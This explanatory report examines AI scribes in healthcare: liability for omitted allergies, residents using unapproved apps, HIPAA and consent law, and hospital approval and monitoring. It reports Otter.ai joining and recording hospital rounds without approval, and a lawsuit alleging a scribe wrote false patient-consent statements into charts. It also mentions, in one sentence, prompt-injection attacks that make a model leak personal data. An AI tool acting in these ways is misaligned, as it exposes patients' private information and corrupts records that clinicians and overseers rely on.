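The company would also argue that it sold a drafting tool and told doctors to check every draft. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*, says patients have limited information about how AI systems work and may struggle to suggest a reasonable alternative design. An error may be impossible to reproduce, because the same AI scribe can write a different note each time it processes the same visit, as Healthcare Dive explains. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against England's health service, advises hospitals to record which version of each tool was in use at any time. In its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, it expects patients to sue the treating NHS organization far more often than the developer.

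### Should the signer carry the whole burden?

A physician quoted in the American Medical Association's *Using health AI in the exam room* tells colleagues that whoever signs the note has "100% of the responsibility." An advantage of this rule is that the patient knows whom to hold accountable, and the doctor cannot blame the student, the software or the hospital that bought it. The rule also gives the doctor a strong reason to read every sentence. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Who owns ambient AI documentation errors?* (2026), most of the hospital informatics chiefs Becker's asked see the clinician as the final checkpoint before information enters the record.

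The rule works best for a doctor who sees the patient alone and signs the note an hour later, because that doctor heard about the allergy and can add it back to the note. The attending in the example never heard about it, so more pressure to read the note carefully would not have helped.

Being responsible for a note also doesn't make someone good at checking it. The physicians in Biro's message experiment missed two-thirds of the errors, even though they knew they were reviewing replies to patients. The insurer Texas Medical Liability Trust warns that doctors may review notes less carefully as they come to rely on scribes, according to Healthcare Dive. If the hospital uses the time saved to book more patients, it makes the problem worse while the attending carries the risk.

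The signer is also badly placed to notice a pattern. Suppose a scribe omits a stated drug allergy from one note in 2,000. An attending who signs 2,000 notes a year will sign about one with this error, may not notice it, and will probably put it down to bad luck if they do. A hospital that produces 400,000 notes a year will have about 200 of these errors, and a vendor with 50 such hospitals will have about 10,000. The hospital and the vendor can discover that the scribe tends to omit allergies, and the vendor can fix it. If the signer pays for every injury, the hospital and the vendor have less reason to look for the problem.

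The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) calls the physician "ultimately responsible". In 2024 Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association criticized the FSMB for making the physician "solely liable" and called for "shared liability", according to Law360. But "ultimately responsible" does not mean "solely liable", because medical boards discipline doctors and do not decide who compensates a patient. A doctor can be fully answerable to the board for signing an unread note while the hospital or vendor pays part of the damages. The FSMB also recommends that hospitals teach doctors about AI tools, give them reports on the tools' performance and review the tools regularly. Still, calling one person "ultimately responsible" makes it easy for everyone else to treat the question of responsibility as settled.

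In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB, 2026) set up a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI, especially tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision. The group may therefore not prioritize AI scribes whose drafts a doctor must review.

### Proposals to share liability

One proposal is to make vendors liable for defective AI even if nobody can show that they were careless. This rule, called strict liability, already applies to many physical products. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims in Britain, Ireland and elsewhere, argues for it in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). The society fears that clinicians will become a "liability sink", facing claims for faults they could neither see nor control. It has a financial interest in moving some of the cost of claims to software companies, but its argument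 that responsibility should lie with whoever has control doesn't depend on that interest.

Britain's Consumer Protection Act dates from 1987 and mainly covers physical goods. Clyde & Co suggests that an X-ray machine with built-in AI might count as a product under the Act while a chatbot might not. If a doctor reasonably relied on a wrong AI output, the patient could therefore have nobody to sue, because the doctor was not negligent and there may be no product liability claim either.

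The European Union has chosen a version of strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, expressly covers software, including AI. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if this is probable and the technology makes it too difficult for the patient to prove. Companies cannot use contracts to exclude this liability. The Medical Protection Society expects the rules to apply in Northern Ireland too, though not in the rest of the UK.

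Critics of wider vendor liability worry about cost. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor quoted in an article by Walsh, says uncertainty about liability raises developers' financing costs, which affects which products reach patients and at what price. Her point could equally support a clear rule, since a company can insure against a known risk more easily than an unknown one.

Deciding when an AI scribe is defective is harder. Every scribe makes mistakes, and vendors tell users to expect them. A court might excuse a product that omits one allergy in 2,000 notes if doctors working unaided omit more. It might be less forgiving if the vendor knew about the problem and could have added a prompt to confirm allergies whenever the draft mentions none. Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, but someone still has to decide what a safe scribe should do.

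Other proposals put more responsibility on hospitals, which choose the tool and decide how many patients each attending sees. The *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians*, from the US insurer The Doctors Company, lists the organization's duties separately from the practitioner's. Hospitals already pay compensation for much of what their employees do wrong, but a hospital that pays only because a resident was negligent can treat the resident as the problem. If it were also held responsible for its own choice of tool and workload, it would have a reason to examine those too.

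Hospitals can also use contracts to share the cost with vendors, without waiting for a new law. CMPA suggests asking whether the vendor accepts responsibility for its own privacy and security failures, and whether each party generally bears the consequences of its own negligence. Large hospital systems can negotiate these terms, but small clinics probably have to take what the vendor offers, and residents and students have no part in the negotiation.

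British policy remains undecided. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare reported in September 2026. It recognized the risk of a liability sink but did not specifically recommend changing product liability law, according to the Medical Protection Society's response in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. The commission (2026) notes that the government has promised to respond separately. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is also reviewing whether software should count as a product.

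None of these proposals would clear the attending in the allergy case, who would still have to explain why nobody asked the man about allergies before giving him penicillin. A strict liability law might make the vendor pay because its scribe left out the allergy, and a tougher rule for hospitals might make the hospital explain why nobody had tested the scribe for such omissions.

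## What can go wrong when a note is made with an unapproved tool?

When a trainee makes a note with an unapproved tool, patient information can go to a company that has no agreement with the hospital, and the hospital may never learn how the note was made. Both problems arise even if every sentence in the note is true. In the penicillin case, the hospital had chosen the AI scribe, so an investigator would know which company to ask for the draft. If a resident had used a phone app instead, the investigator might not know that a recording existed.

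### From the phone to the chart

Suppose a second-year resident is running late in a US hospital clinic where residents don't have access to the approved scribe. The patient is a 58-year-old man who drives a school bus and blacked out at the wheel on Monday. His wife is with him. The resident opens a free transcription app on a personal phone, using a personal account, and puts the phone on the desk.

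The phone makes an audio file. If the phone backs up automatically, a second copy goes to the resident's own cloud storage. The app sends the audio to the servers of the company that runs it. That company may transcribe the audio itself or pay another firm to do it, and it may send the transcript to yet another firm whose language model writes the note. Any of these companies might keep a copy, but the resident sees only the finished note.

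During the visit, the wife mentions that she has started taking antidepressants, so the recording contains health information about her too. Kuhn cites a study in which AI-generated notes included personal information about people other than the patient, and points out that the patient's consent does not fully address this.

The app's terms of service determine how long the company keeps the audio and text, whether its employees may listen, and whether it may use the material to train AI models. The resident accepted those terms when installing the app, perhaps years earlier to record lectures. Deleting the note from the phone may not delete the company's copy.

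The resident pastes the note into the EHR, corrects a few words and sends it to the attending. The EHR records who entered the text and when, but the note looks much like one the resident typed. If the phone used a mobile network instead of the hospital's Wi-Fi, the hospital's network has no record of the upload. The attending signs the note without knowing to check it for an AI scribe's typical errors.

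A year later the resident finishes training. The hospital closes the resident's EHR account, but the personal account still holds the bus driver's visit.

### A transcription bot at hospital rounds

On September 23, 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital met online for hepatology rounds, where they discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined the meeting and recorded it without notice. The recording was in the account of a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023.

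The details come from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool*, a letter to the hospital dated October 27, 2025. The physician had joined the meeting group with a personal email address, against hospital policy, and the organizer never removed it from the invitation. The meeting therefore stayed in the physician's personal calendar for more than a year. When the physician installed Otter.ai on a personal device in September 2024, the tool found the invitation and used its link to join.

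The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients who were in the hospital at the time. The hospital learned of the recording because the tool automatically sent an email after the meeting with a summary and access to the transcript. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 had apparently left the hospital.

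Getting the recording itself deleted was harder. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete it, but the physician did not respond. The commissioner's office wrote that the hospital should have asked the company directly. Thirteen months after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that the recording had been deleted.

The hospital reported the breach on December 17, 2024, and sent letters to five of the patients that day. The other two had died. The commissioner's office imposed no fine but recommended that hosts admit each participant to online meetings manually and that the hospital audit its process for ending departing staff's access. Carters' *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* (2026) presents the case as an example of the privacy risks of unapproved AI tools.

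The physician had completed privacy training in 2021 and 2022, but it did not cover AI. The hospital later rewrote the training and gave it to medical learners first, in June 2025. They now learn that entering patient information into an unapproved tool is a privacy breach and can lead to discipline or a personal fine of up to $200,000.

This breach was discovered because the tool emailed so many people. The app in the bus driver's visit would send its note only to the resident, so a hospital could go years without learning of such recordings. This also makes unapproved use hard to count.

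### The agreement that HIPAA requires

HIPAA lets a US hospital share patient information with a company that works for it, such as a scribe vendor, if the two have a business associate agreement. This contract limits what the company may do with the information. The company must protect it, report breaches to the hospital and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the information if feasible.

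Under an agreement, these duties would apply to the app company and to the firms that transcribe the bus driver's recording and write the note. Without one, the hospital has no contract to enforce, and the resident has only the terms of service to rely on. Tran (2026), a lawyer writing for a Louisiana malpractice insurer, adds in *This Encounter is Being Recorded* that consumer recording devices often lack encryption guarantees or audit logs. Without an audit log, nobody could find out later who had opened the file.

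Some apps offer a business associate agreement to any user who clicks a box. A family doctor who owns a practice can accept it on the practice's behalf, but a resident normally has no authority to sign contracts for a hospital. A resident's click therefore does not make the app an approved tool.

A patient's spoken consent to being recorded does not replace the agreement either. HIPAA lets patients authorize a disclosure, but only in writing, and the form must state what information will go to whom, for what purpose and until when.

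If the hospital learns of the recording, it must treat it as a breach under HIPAA unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information has been compromised. The assessment has to consider how sensitive the information is, who received it, whether anyone viewed it and how far the risk has been reduced. The hospital can probably judge the sensitivity from the note, but for the other three factors it depends on information from the tool's company, which has no obligation to provide it.

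After a breach, the hospital must notify the patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. Under HIPAA, a breach counts as discovered once anyone in the hospital's workforce, other than the person who committed it, knows about it. If the attending sees the app running on the resident's phone and does nothing, the 60 days may already have started, even though the hospital's privacy office doesn't know.

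### Why removing the name is not enough

A more careful resident might skip the recording and type a summary of the visit into a chatbot, leaving out the patient's name. HIPAA does not restrict de-identified information, but it recognizes only two methods of de-identification.

The first method, Safe Harbor, requires removing 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, addresses, exact dates, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, full-face photographs and any other unique characteristic. The hospital must also not know of any way the remaining information could identify the patient.

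| Detail in the resident's summary | Does Safe Harbor allow it? | What could stay |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's name | No | Nothing |
| Clinic visit on October 8 | No | The year |
| Age 58 | Yes | The age (ages over 89 become "90 or older") |
| Home in a town of 6,000 people | No | The state |
| Blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat | Yes | All of it |
| Blacked out while driving a school bus | Probably not | "Blacked out while driving" |

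Residents are most likely to get the last row wrong, because "school bus driver" does not look like an identifier. But a local newspaper has probably reported the accident, and anyone who searches for it may find the driver's name. If the resident knows about the report, removing everything else on the list does not help.

In the second method, Expert Determination, someone with statistical training must conclude that the risk of the recipient identifying the patient from the data, alone or combined with other available information, is very small, and document the analysis. An expert is needed because details that are harmless separately can identify a person when combined.

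For example, take a town of 20,000 people whose birthdays are spread evenly over 80 years. Date of birth and sex give 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations. The chance that nobody else in town shares a particular person's combination is:

(1 − 1/58,400)¹⁹'⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.71

So those two details would single out about seven residents in ten. A research group preparing a database can pay for this kind of analysis, but a medical resident with ten minutes before the next patient can't do it.

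Audio is even harder to de-identify because people say names aloud and voiceprints are on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers. Some AI scribes create a voiceprint to tell speakers apart, according to Mondaq's *Ready, Set, Press Pause*.

Some schools are stricter than HIPAA. HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule would allow an age, symptoms and laboratory values on their own, but George Washington University treats pasting them into a public chatbot as a violation. Under the stricter rule, students don't have to judge whether a stranger could identify the patient from those details.

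### Who has to agree to the recording

Whether it is legal to record the conversation is a separate question that depends on the state. Federal law and most states allow a recording if one person in the conversation consents. New York is one of these states and had no law on ambient AI tools in July 2026, according to the *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026) from CHCANYS, the state's association of community health centers.

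In a one-party state, the resident's consent is enough because the resident takes part in the conversation. The recording may then be legal under eavesdropping law but still violate HIPAA. The resident's consent doesn't cover what the bus driver and his wife say to each other after the resident steps out to find the attending. Deliberately leaving the phone recording during that time could be a crime.

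Mondaq reports that more than a dozen states require everyone's consent to a recording. In those states, the wife has to agree too. If she changes her mind halfway through the visit, the resident can stop the app, but the first half is already on a company's server.

Three states have also passed laws on AI in patient care that affect scribes or AI-written messages.

| Law | What it requires | Does the patient have to agree? | Who enforces it |
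|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, August 2026 | Spoken disclosure before recording for AI transcription | No | Licensing boards |
| Rhode Island, June 2026 | Notice to the patient, and a review of the AI documentation for accuracy | No | The law names nobody |
| California AB 3030 | Disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's care, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them | No | Medical boards, for physicians |

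The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 649* (2026) covers "any recording device, software, or service," so a resident has to disclose a personal app just as they would a hospital's AI scribe. The act applies to licensed professionals and does not clearly cover a medical student who starts the recording. Someone who breaks the rule may face action by their licensing board, but is immune from civil liability unless they were grossly negligent or acted willfully.

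Tran explains that a doctor in Louisiana may legally record even if the patient objects, because the act requires disclosure, not consent. Tran advises staff to be ready to tell patients how long the audio is kept, who processes it and whether it is used to train a model. A resident using a free app probably can't answer any of these questions. A second Louisiana law, Act 965, bars anyone in a conversation from using recording eyeglasses to record or transcribe the conversation before notifying the others.

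Rhode Island's AI disclosure requirement is one sentence long, and Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) quotes it in full. The requirement does not include a right to refuse, although a sponsor of the bill says in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026) that patients will have "the option to opt-out." The law has no penalties or formal enforcement mechanism, according to Mondaq's *Rhode Island Becomes First State To Require AI Scribe Disclosure*.

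Still, Rhode Island has made reviewing the draft a legal duty. The sentence that creates this duty doesn't specify whether the resident or the attending must do it. If the resident hides the app, the attending can't knowingly review an AI draft. According to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), a separate law requires written consent for AI used in recorded therapy sessions, so notice alone is not enough for psychiatry residents there.

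California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer when a clinic uses AI to write or speak to patients, such as in instructions after a visit. The disclaimer is unnecessary if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, according to Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024). A student's review would presumably not be enough. AB 3030 does not cover recording in the exam room, which falls under an older California law requiring the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation.

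### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

Approving an AI scribe does not mean that patients have agreed to it. Patients have sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, over an AI tool it chose itself. Heidi de Marco (2025) describes the complaint in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. Sharp began using Abridge's scribe in April 2025. Jose Saucedo, the plaintiff, had an appointment at a Sharp clinic that July and says he learned of the recording only when he read his notes.

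According to the complaint, the software automatically added statements to charts that patients knew about the recording and had consented. Saucedo says nobody had told him he was being recorded. When he contacted Sharp, it allegedly apologized and said the audio could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, according to an estimate in the complaint. The complaint seeks damages, corrected records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. ArcaMax reports that it also refers to damages of $5,000 per violation under the state penal code. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would total $500 million, but the complaint does not give a total. The court would also first have to let the case proceed as a class action. Sharp has declined to comment on pending litigation.

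EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reported that the case was still open in April 2026, and Holland & Knight (2026) listed it among AI lawsuits in May. Its status in December is unclear. The claims are allegations, and Sharp may have a different account of what its clinicians told patients.

If the allegation about the charts is true, doctors signed notes describing a consent conversation that never happened. Such a statement is easy to skim because it looks like standard wording and has nothing to do with the patient's illness. A consumer app could add the same statement to the bus driver's note. Before signing a note that contains it, an attending who wasn't in the room at the start of the visit should ask the patient whether the conversation took place.

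A similar suit against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, filed on April 8, 2026, also concerns Abridge's scribe, TechTarget reports. The plaintiffs argue that the violation happens "at the moment of interception," so deleting the audio afterward would not undo it, according to Alston & Bird. They did not sue Abridge, even though the recordings went to its servers. Abridge's website has a script for asking patients for consent, according to EMARKETER, but clinicians still have to use it.

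A medical resident in California who secretly used a personal app could face the same claim about the recording, and would have no hospital agreement or consent procedure to cite in their defense.

### A note that nobody can trace

The bus driver tells the resident that he still takes "the blood thinner." The hospital's medication list identifies it as apixaban. The app has no access to the list, and its draft lists warfarin, an older blood thinner, instead. The resident is thinking about the blackout and doesn't notice the error.

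A scribe connected to the EHR could compare the draft with the medication list, though not every approved scribe does this. Some of the errors that Fox and colleagues found came from scribes that also had no patient record to use.

Next, the clinic refers the man to a cardiologist, who copies "warfarin" from the note into a letter. Two months later the man falls and arrives at another hospital with internal bleeding. The doctors there read the letter and give him vitamin K, which counteracts warfarin but not apixaban. By now the mistake is in three sets of records, and correcting the clinic note would not correct the others. Nobody seems to have measured how often errors from AI drafts spread like this.

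An investigator would want to know how "warfarin" got into the note. The patient could have used the wrong name, the speech recognition could have transcribed him incorrectly, the language model could have added it, or the resident could have typed it. Each error would need a different remedy. The investigator could tell them apart in a few minutes with the transcript and the unedited draft, but the hospital has neither because both are in the resident's personal account.

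The hospital also has no record of which model wrote the text. A company can change the model behind a consumer app without telling its users, so the app the investigator tests in January may not work like the one the resident used in October. If an approved scribe had made the mistake and the hospital logged versions, staff could look for the same error in other notes from that version and add the case to their error reports. A resident who finds a mistake in a draft from a secret app has a good reason not to report it, because the report could reveal that they used the app.

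In a lawsuit, the patient's lawyer might demand the audio, transcript and draft from the resident or the app company, and the hospital could see them for the first time in court. A resident who deletes the account after a complaint may make matters worse by destroying evidence.

The patient might struggle to get the recording without a lawsuit. According to the American Medical Association, a Washington judge ruled that patients had no right to a clinic's scribe recordings, reasoning that the audio serves administrative purposes, much like handwritten notes. It is unclear whether a court would view a recording in a resident's private account the same way.

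Even an approved tool may not leave a complete audit trail, because the hospital may delete recordings soon after sign-off to protect privacy. But the hospital can weigh the loss of the recordings against the privacy benefit and decide how long to keep them. With a personal app, the resident and the company make that decision, often without thinking about it.

### If the draft is just as good

A resident might object that the app writes better notes than the hospital's scribe, which could well be true. General-purpose models have outscored specialist medical products in some tests, and a consumer app may even use the same language model as an approved scribe.

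Suppose the approved and unapproved tools produced identical notes about the bus driver. The notes would be equally accurate, but only the approved tool's company would have a contractual duty to protect his information and tell the hospital about a breach, and the hospital could retrieve only that tool's draft if a question came up later. The resident can't judge data protection or traceability from reading the note because they depend on arrangements around the software, whereas accuracy depends mainly on the software itself and the person who checks the note.

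The resident could try to address the privacy concern by running a language model offline on a personal laptop. No outside company would then receive the patient information, so the missing business associate agreement would matter much less. However, the information would be on a laptop that the hospital had not secured and that could be stolen. The hospital would still have no log and no copy of the draft.

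A secure chatbot that a hospital provides for general use protects patient information. But if a resident pastes its text into a chart and nobody links the chat to that patient, the note may be almost as hard to trace as one from a private app.

The resident's own experience is also not enough evidence that the app is accurate. A resident who has found few mistakes in the app's notes may have missed some, as the physicians did in the experiment with planted errors, and nobody else can check. But the hospital should not assume that its own scribe is more accurate if it has never compared the scribe's drafts with recordings of real visits.

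If the resident is right about the app, the hospital should want to know, because its other clinicians are working with a worse tool. The resident can suggest that the hospital test the app, with an agreement in place and patients who have consented. In the meantime, the resident can type the bus driver's note.

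## How do hospitals approve tools and control unapproved use?

US hospitals have to judge whether an AI scribe is good enough for their patients, because no federal agency vets the software first. Some, such as OHSU, give this job to a committee. Hospitals have a harder time stopping staff from using tools that haven't been reviewed, since many of these run on personal phones. In one survey, about one in six health workers and administrators admitted using an unauthorized AI tool.

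### How common unapproved use is

That figure comes from Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical reference software to hospitals. A research firm surveyed 256 healthcare providers and 262 administrators online for the company in December 2025. Across both groups, 40% had encountered an unauthorized AI tool at work and 17% had used one. One in 10 reported using one for direct patient care.

Healthcare Dive describes the 40% figure as the share who knew of colleagues using unapproved tools. It is not the share of staff who use them, because many people can know of the same colleague. The 17% is closer to a measure of use, but it includes administrators, who may never write a patient note. It also depends on people knowing which tools their hospital has approved and being willing to admit that they used others.

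In Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026), 14% of providers with less than five years' experience had used an unapproved tool, which is the closest figure to one for trainees. The company takes this as a sign that hospitals are wrong to see unapproved use mainly as a problem among residents and younger clinicians. But the survey covered 256 providers, so this group can't have been large, and the figure does not separate residents from other new clinicians. The Romanian hospital survey counted residents separately, but its figure covers all regular use of AI, approved or not.

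Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest, because it sells specialist AI tools and uses the results to recommend such tools over the ones clinicians find themselves.

### Why people use tools nobody has approved

According to Wolters Kluwer, 45% of providers who had used an unapproved tool did so mainly to work faster, 26% out of curiosity and 24% because it worked better than the approved tools. If providers used such tools at the overall rate of 17%, these percentages are based on only about 44 people.

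An approved tool can work poorly in a particular specialty. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, told KFF Health News in a story carried by HealthDay (2026) that Kaiser's Abridge scribe misses emotional tone. A manic patient's way of speaking can matter more than the words. Boyer mostly ignores the scribe, but a resident with the same complaint and more patients might try another app.

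Staff may also not know the rules. Doximity surveyed 3,151 US physicians in 15 specialties, in two rounds between March 2025 and January 2026. Forty-seven percent said the "AI decision-making process" at their institution was "still evolving", and only 8% found the process clear and understood the policies. The question was partly about how the institution makes decisions, so a physician could know that ChatGPT was forbidden and still choose "still evolving". Doximity, which offers a free AI scribe, surveyed its own members and cautions that the results may not apply to all physicians.

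In the Wolters Kluwer survey, only 29% of providers were aware of their organization's main AI policies, and 9% helped develop them, compared with 30% of administrators. In a separate Wolters Kluwer survey of physician assistants, 32% said their workplace had clear guidelines for safe AI use (Physicians Practice, 2026).

### From a request to an approved tool

If the resident who recorded the bus driver is training at OHSU and wants the hospital to adopt the phone app, the request goes to the AI Governance Committee, which has an intake form for AI projects across the university. OHSU keeps a registry of approved and prohibited tools on its IT security portal. Staff may use only approved tools, so an app on neither list is off limits for patient care.

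OHSU's residency policy does not describe the committee's checks. Two other documents give a good idea of what those checks should include: Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, written for US hospitals, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*.

The privacy and security review checks where the audio goes, who can open it and how long the company keeps it. NHS England requires a formal data protection assessment and a safety officer who records possible hazards, such as a missing detail or a note that arrives late. It also warns of attacks specific to language models, in which instructions in the input text make the model reveal personal data.

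The hospital then needs a contract with the company. In the US, HIPAA requires a business associate agreement, and Joint Commission and CHAI suggest further terms. These can give the hospital the right to audit the company, forbid the company to re-identify anonymized patients and let the hospital decide whether the company may make money from the data. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) says hospitals should have a contractual right to address performance when the company updates its AI model. Without that right, a hospital could end up using a version of a scribe that it hasn't tested.

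The hospital then tests the tool locally. Joint Commission and CHAI advise asking the company how it tested the tool and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. An AI scribe that does well with quiet, one-to-one visits in standard English may do worse in a clinic where many patients have strong accents or speech impairments.

A pilot shows how the tool performs in real visits. At UC Davis, the AI oversight committee helped design the short survey physicians used to rate their drafts. Taylor and colleagues report that entering the ratings for one draft took a median of 38 seconds, yet most physicians did not finish their share despite repeated reminders. The pilot still found enough potentially serious errors to show that physicians had to keep reviewing drafts carefully.

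The choice of participants also affects which problems a pilot reveals. Of the 31 physicians in the UC Davis pilot, 23 worked in family practice or internal medicine and none was a psychiatrist, so a problem like Boyer's could easily have gone unnoticed. A hospital that plans to give residents a scribe should include residents in its pilot, because attendings may catch errors that residents would miss.

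Pilots also need an end date, or a free trial can become permanent without the hospital deciding to adopt the tool. NHS England limits pilots to four months, and suppliers must still meet its requirements during that time.

Before the wider launch, staff need training on the specific product, including where to put the microphone, which findings to say aloud and how to correct a draft. They may need more training after an update. A residency program may still make its residents wait before using the product.

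Hospitals monitor a tool for as long as they use it. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions and only periodic checks on tools that help with documentation. AI scribes help with documentation, but their errors can lead to the wrong treatment, just as errors in a decision tool can. If a scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, the next doctor may prescribe penicillin.

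A hospital that tracks editing rates, as Taylor and colleagues suggest, also needs to compare some drafts with recordings to learn whether the unedited ones were accurate. At UC Davis, technical problems kept the vendor from supplying editing data for most of the notes. That is a good reason to follow NHS England's advice that hospitals collect and analyze monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

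If a tool performs badly, the hospital has to withdraw it. OHSU could presumably move it to the prohibited list. Agreeing on the grounds for withdrawal beforehand would help, because a hospital that has reorganized its clinics around an AI scribe will be reluctant to switch it off. The grounds could be, for example, a set number of omitted allergies in a sample of 200 notes. The hospital also needs a replacement ready, or some clinicians may use unapproved tools on their phones.

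### What outside bodies check

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published its guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Hospitals can interpret it to suit their circumstances, according to CHAI (2025).

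In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification. It assesses how a hospital governs AI but does not evaluate individual products (Hooper Lundy, *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care*, 2026). A certified hospital has shown that it has a process for choosing and monitoring tools, but its AI scribe could still omit more information than one at an uncertified hospital.

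England has gone further in setting requirements for the products themselves. NHS England issued minimum standards for AI scribes in April 2025. On June 9, its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned in a letter that clinicians were still widely using products that did not meet them, Sky News (2025) reported. HSJ reported that NHS bodies had to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with the suppliers. He also wrote that the local trust, practice or individual clinician would be liable for using such a product.

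Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* reports that the letter described free trials and direct purchases "both by individuals and organisations". A trainee could therefore have used a non-compliant scribe because the practice supplied it.

David Wrigley of the British Medical Association told Sky News that general practitioners lack the technical knowledge to vet these products and that NHS England should do it. NHS England has since set up a supplier registry, which only partly meets this request. Suppliers certify themselves and upload their evidence, and NHS England does a preliminary check that each submission is complete. NHS England does not endorse the suppliers, so a hospital still has to read the evidence and judge the product.

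On July 29, 2026, the UK's medicines and devices regulator clarified which AI scribes count as medical devices. According to NHS England, products meant to support diagnosis or treatment count, but some that only transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review do not. An update that adds suggested diagnoses could therefore change a scribe's legal status, and hospitals are supposed to watch for such changes.

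### The US health IT rule

In the HealthDay story, Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, told KFF Health News that "there is currently no safeguard in place" to vet scribe software at the US federal level. State laws such as Louisiana's and Rhode Island's cover telling patients about the scribe or reviewing its notes, but not testing the software.

The closest thing to federal vetting is the certification of EHR software by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and end requirements for "model cards", which describe how a developer built and tested an AI tool. ONC received more than 6,400 comments by the end of February 2026, and the American Hospital Association opposed dropping the model cards and the privacy and security criteria,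 according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

ONC published a narrower final rule on October 28, 2026. Most of it takes effect on December 28, and some changes follow on January 1. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule removes 14 certification criteria and keeps those on privacy and security. The rule also drops the model card requirements and lets developers attest that they meet the design requirement instead of reporting formal tests of their designs with users.

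Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to do more of the vetting themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC argued for the change on the grounds that few clinicians looked at the model cards. Both points can be true, since a hospital committee might study model cards that busy doctors don't open.

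Losing the model cards matters less for AI scribes, because the cards were for tools that advise clinicians and would not have shown how often a scribe omits an allergy. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026.

### Ways to control unapproved use

Hospitals can block websites, audit records, discipline staff, encourage people to report problems, or provide an approved tool. The evidence on how well these methods work is mostly indirect, from surveys and individual incidents. The bus driver's visit is a useful test of these methods because the resident used a personal phone and nobody noticed.

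Blocking chatbot sites on the hospital network would not have stopped that recording if the phone was using mobile data. It would stop someone from pasting a chart into a chatbot on a ward computer, and a new trainee who saw the blocked page would at least learn that the site isn't allowed. But some people will switch from the ward computer, where the hospital might have a log, to a phone, where it has none. An episode of Fierce Healthcare's podcast with Wolters Kluwer's chief technology officer suggests that a blanket ban may not be the best approach, though this is the opinion of a company that sells an alternative.

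An audit of the EHR might have found the bus driver's note, for example by looking for long passages pasted in at once. But notes copied from an approved scribe or drafted in another program show the same pattern. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 notes come from unapproved tools, and a check flags 16 of them along with 10% of the other 980. It would flag 114 notes, and 98 of those (86%) would not have come from unapproved tools. With numbers like these, a flag is a reason to ask the resident how they wrote the note, but not nearly enough to justify punishment. In the Ontario case, the hospital learned of the recording from an email the tool sent.

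Discipline can deter people only if they expect to be caught. OHSU can discipline staff who enter patient information into a tool it has not approved, but the resident in the bus driver's case had little reason to fear discovery. Publishing standards is not enough either. In England, clinicians were still widely using non-compliant scribes two months after the standards were published, though this does not show whether the threat of liability later persuaded them to stop.

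Hospitals could discover hidden use of unapproved tools by letting people report it without punishment. At OHSU, people should report violations to the program director, the graduate medical education office or the integrity office. Few residents would admit to using an unapproved app if the report went to the director who decides on their promotion.

Joint Commission and CHAI recommend voluntary, confidential reporting of AI safety events, with identities removed before an independent organization shares the lessons. They expect this to reveal patterns across hospitals, but that expectation is based on reasoning rather than results. They also designed the system for safety problems in general rather than for staff who break the rules. A hospital can promise not to punish staff for honest reports, but it can't promise to keep the reports secret, because HIPAA may require it to tell patients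 if their information went to an outside company.

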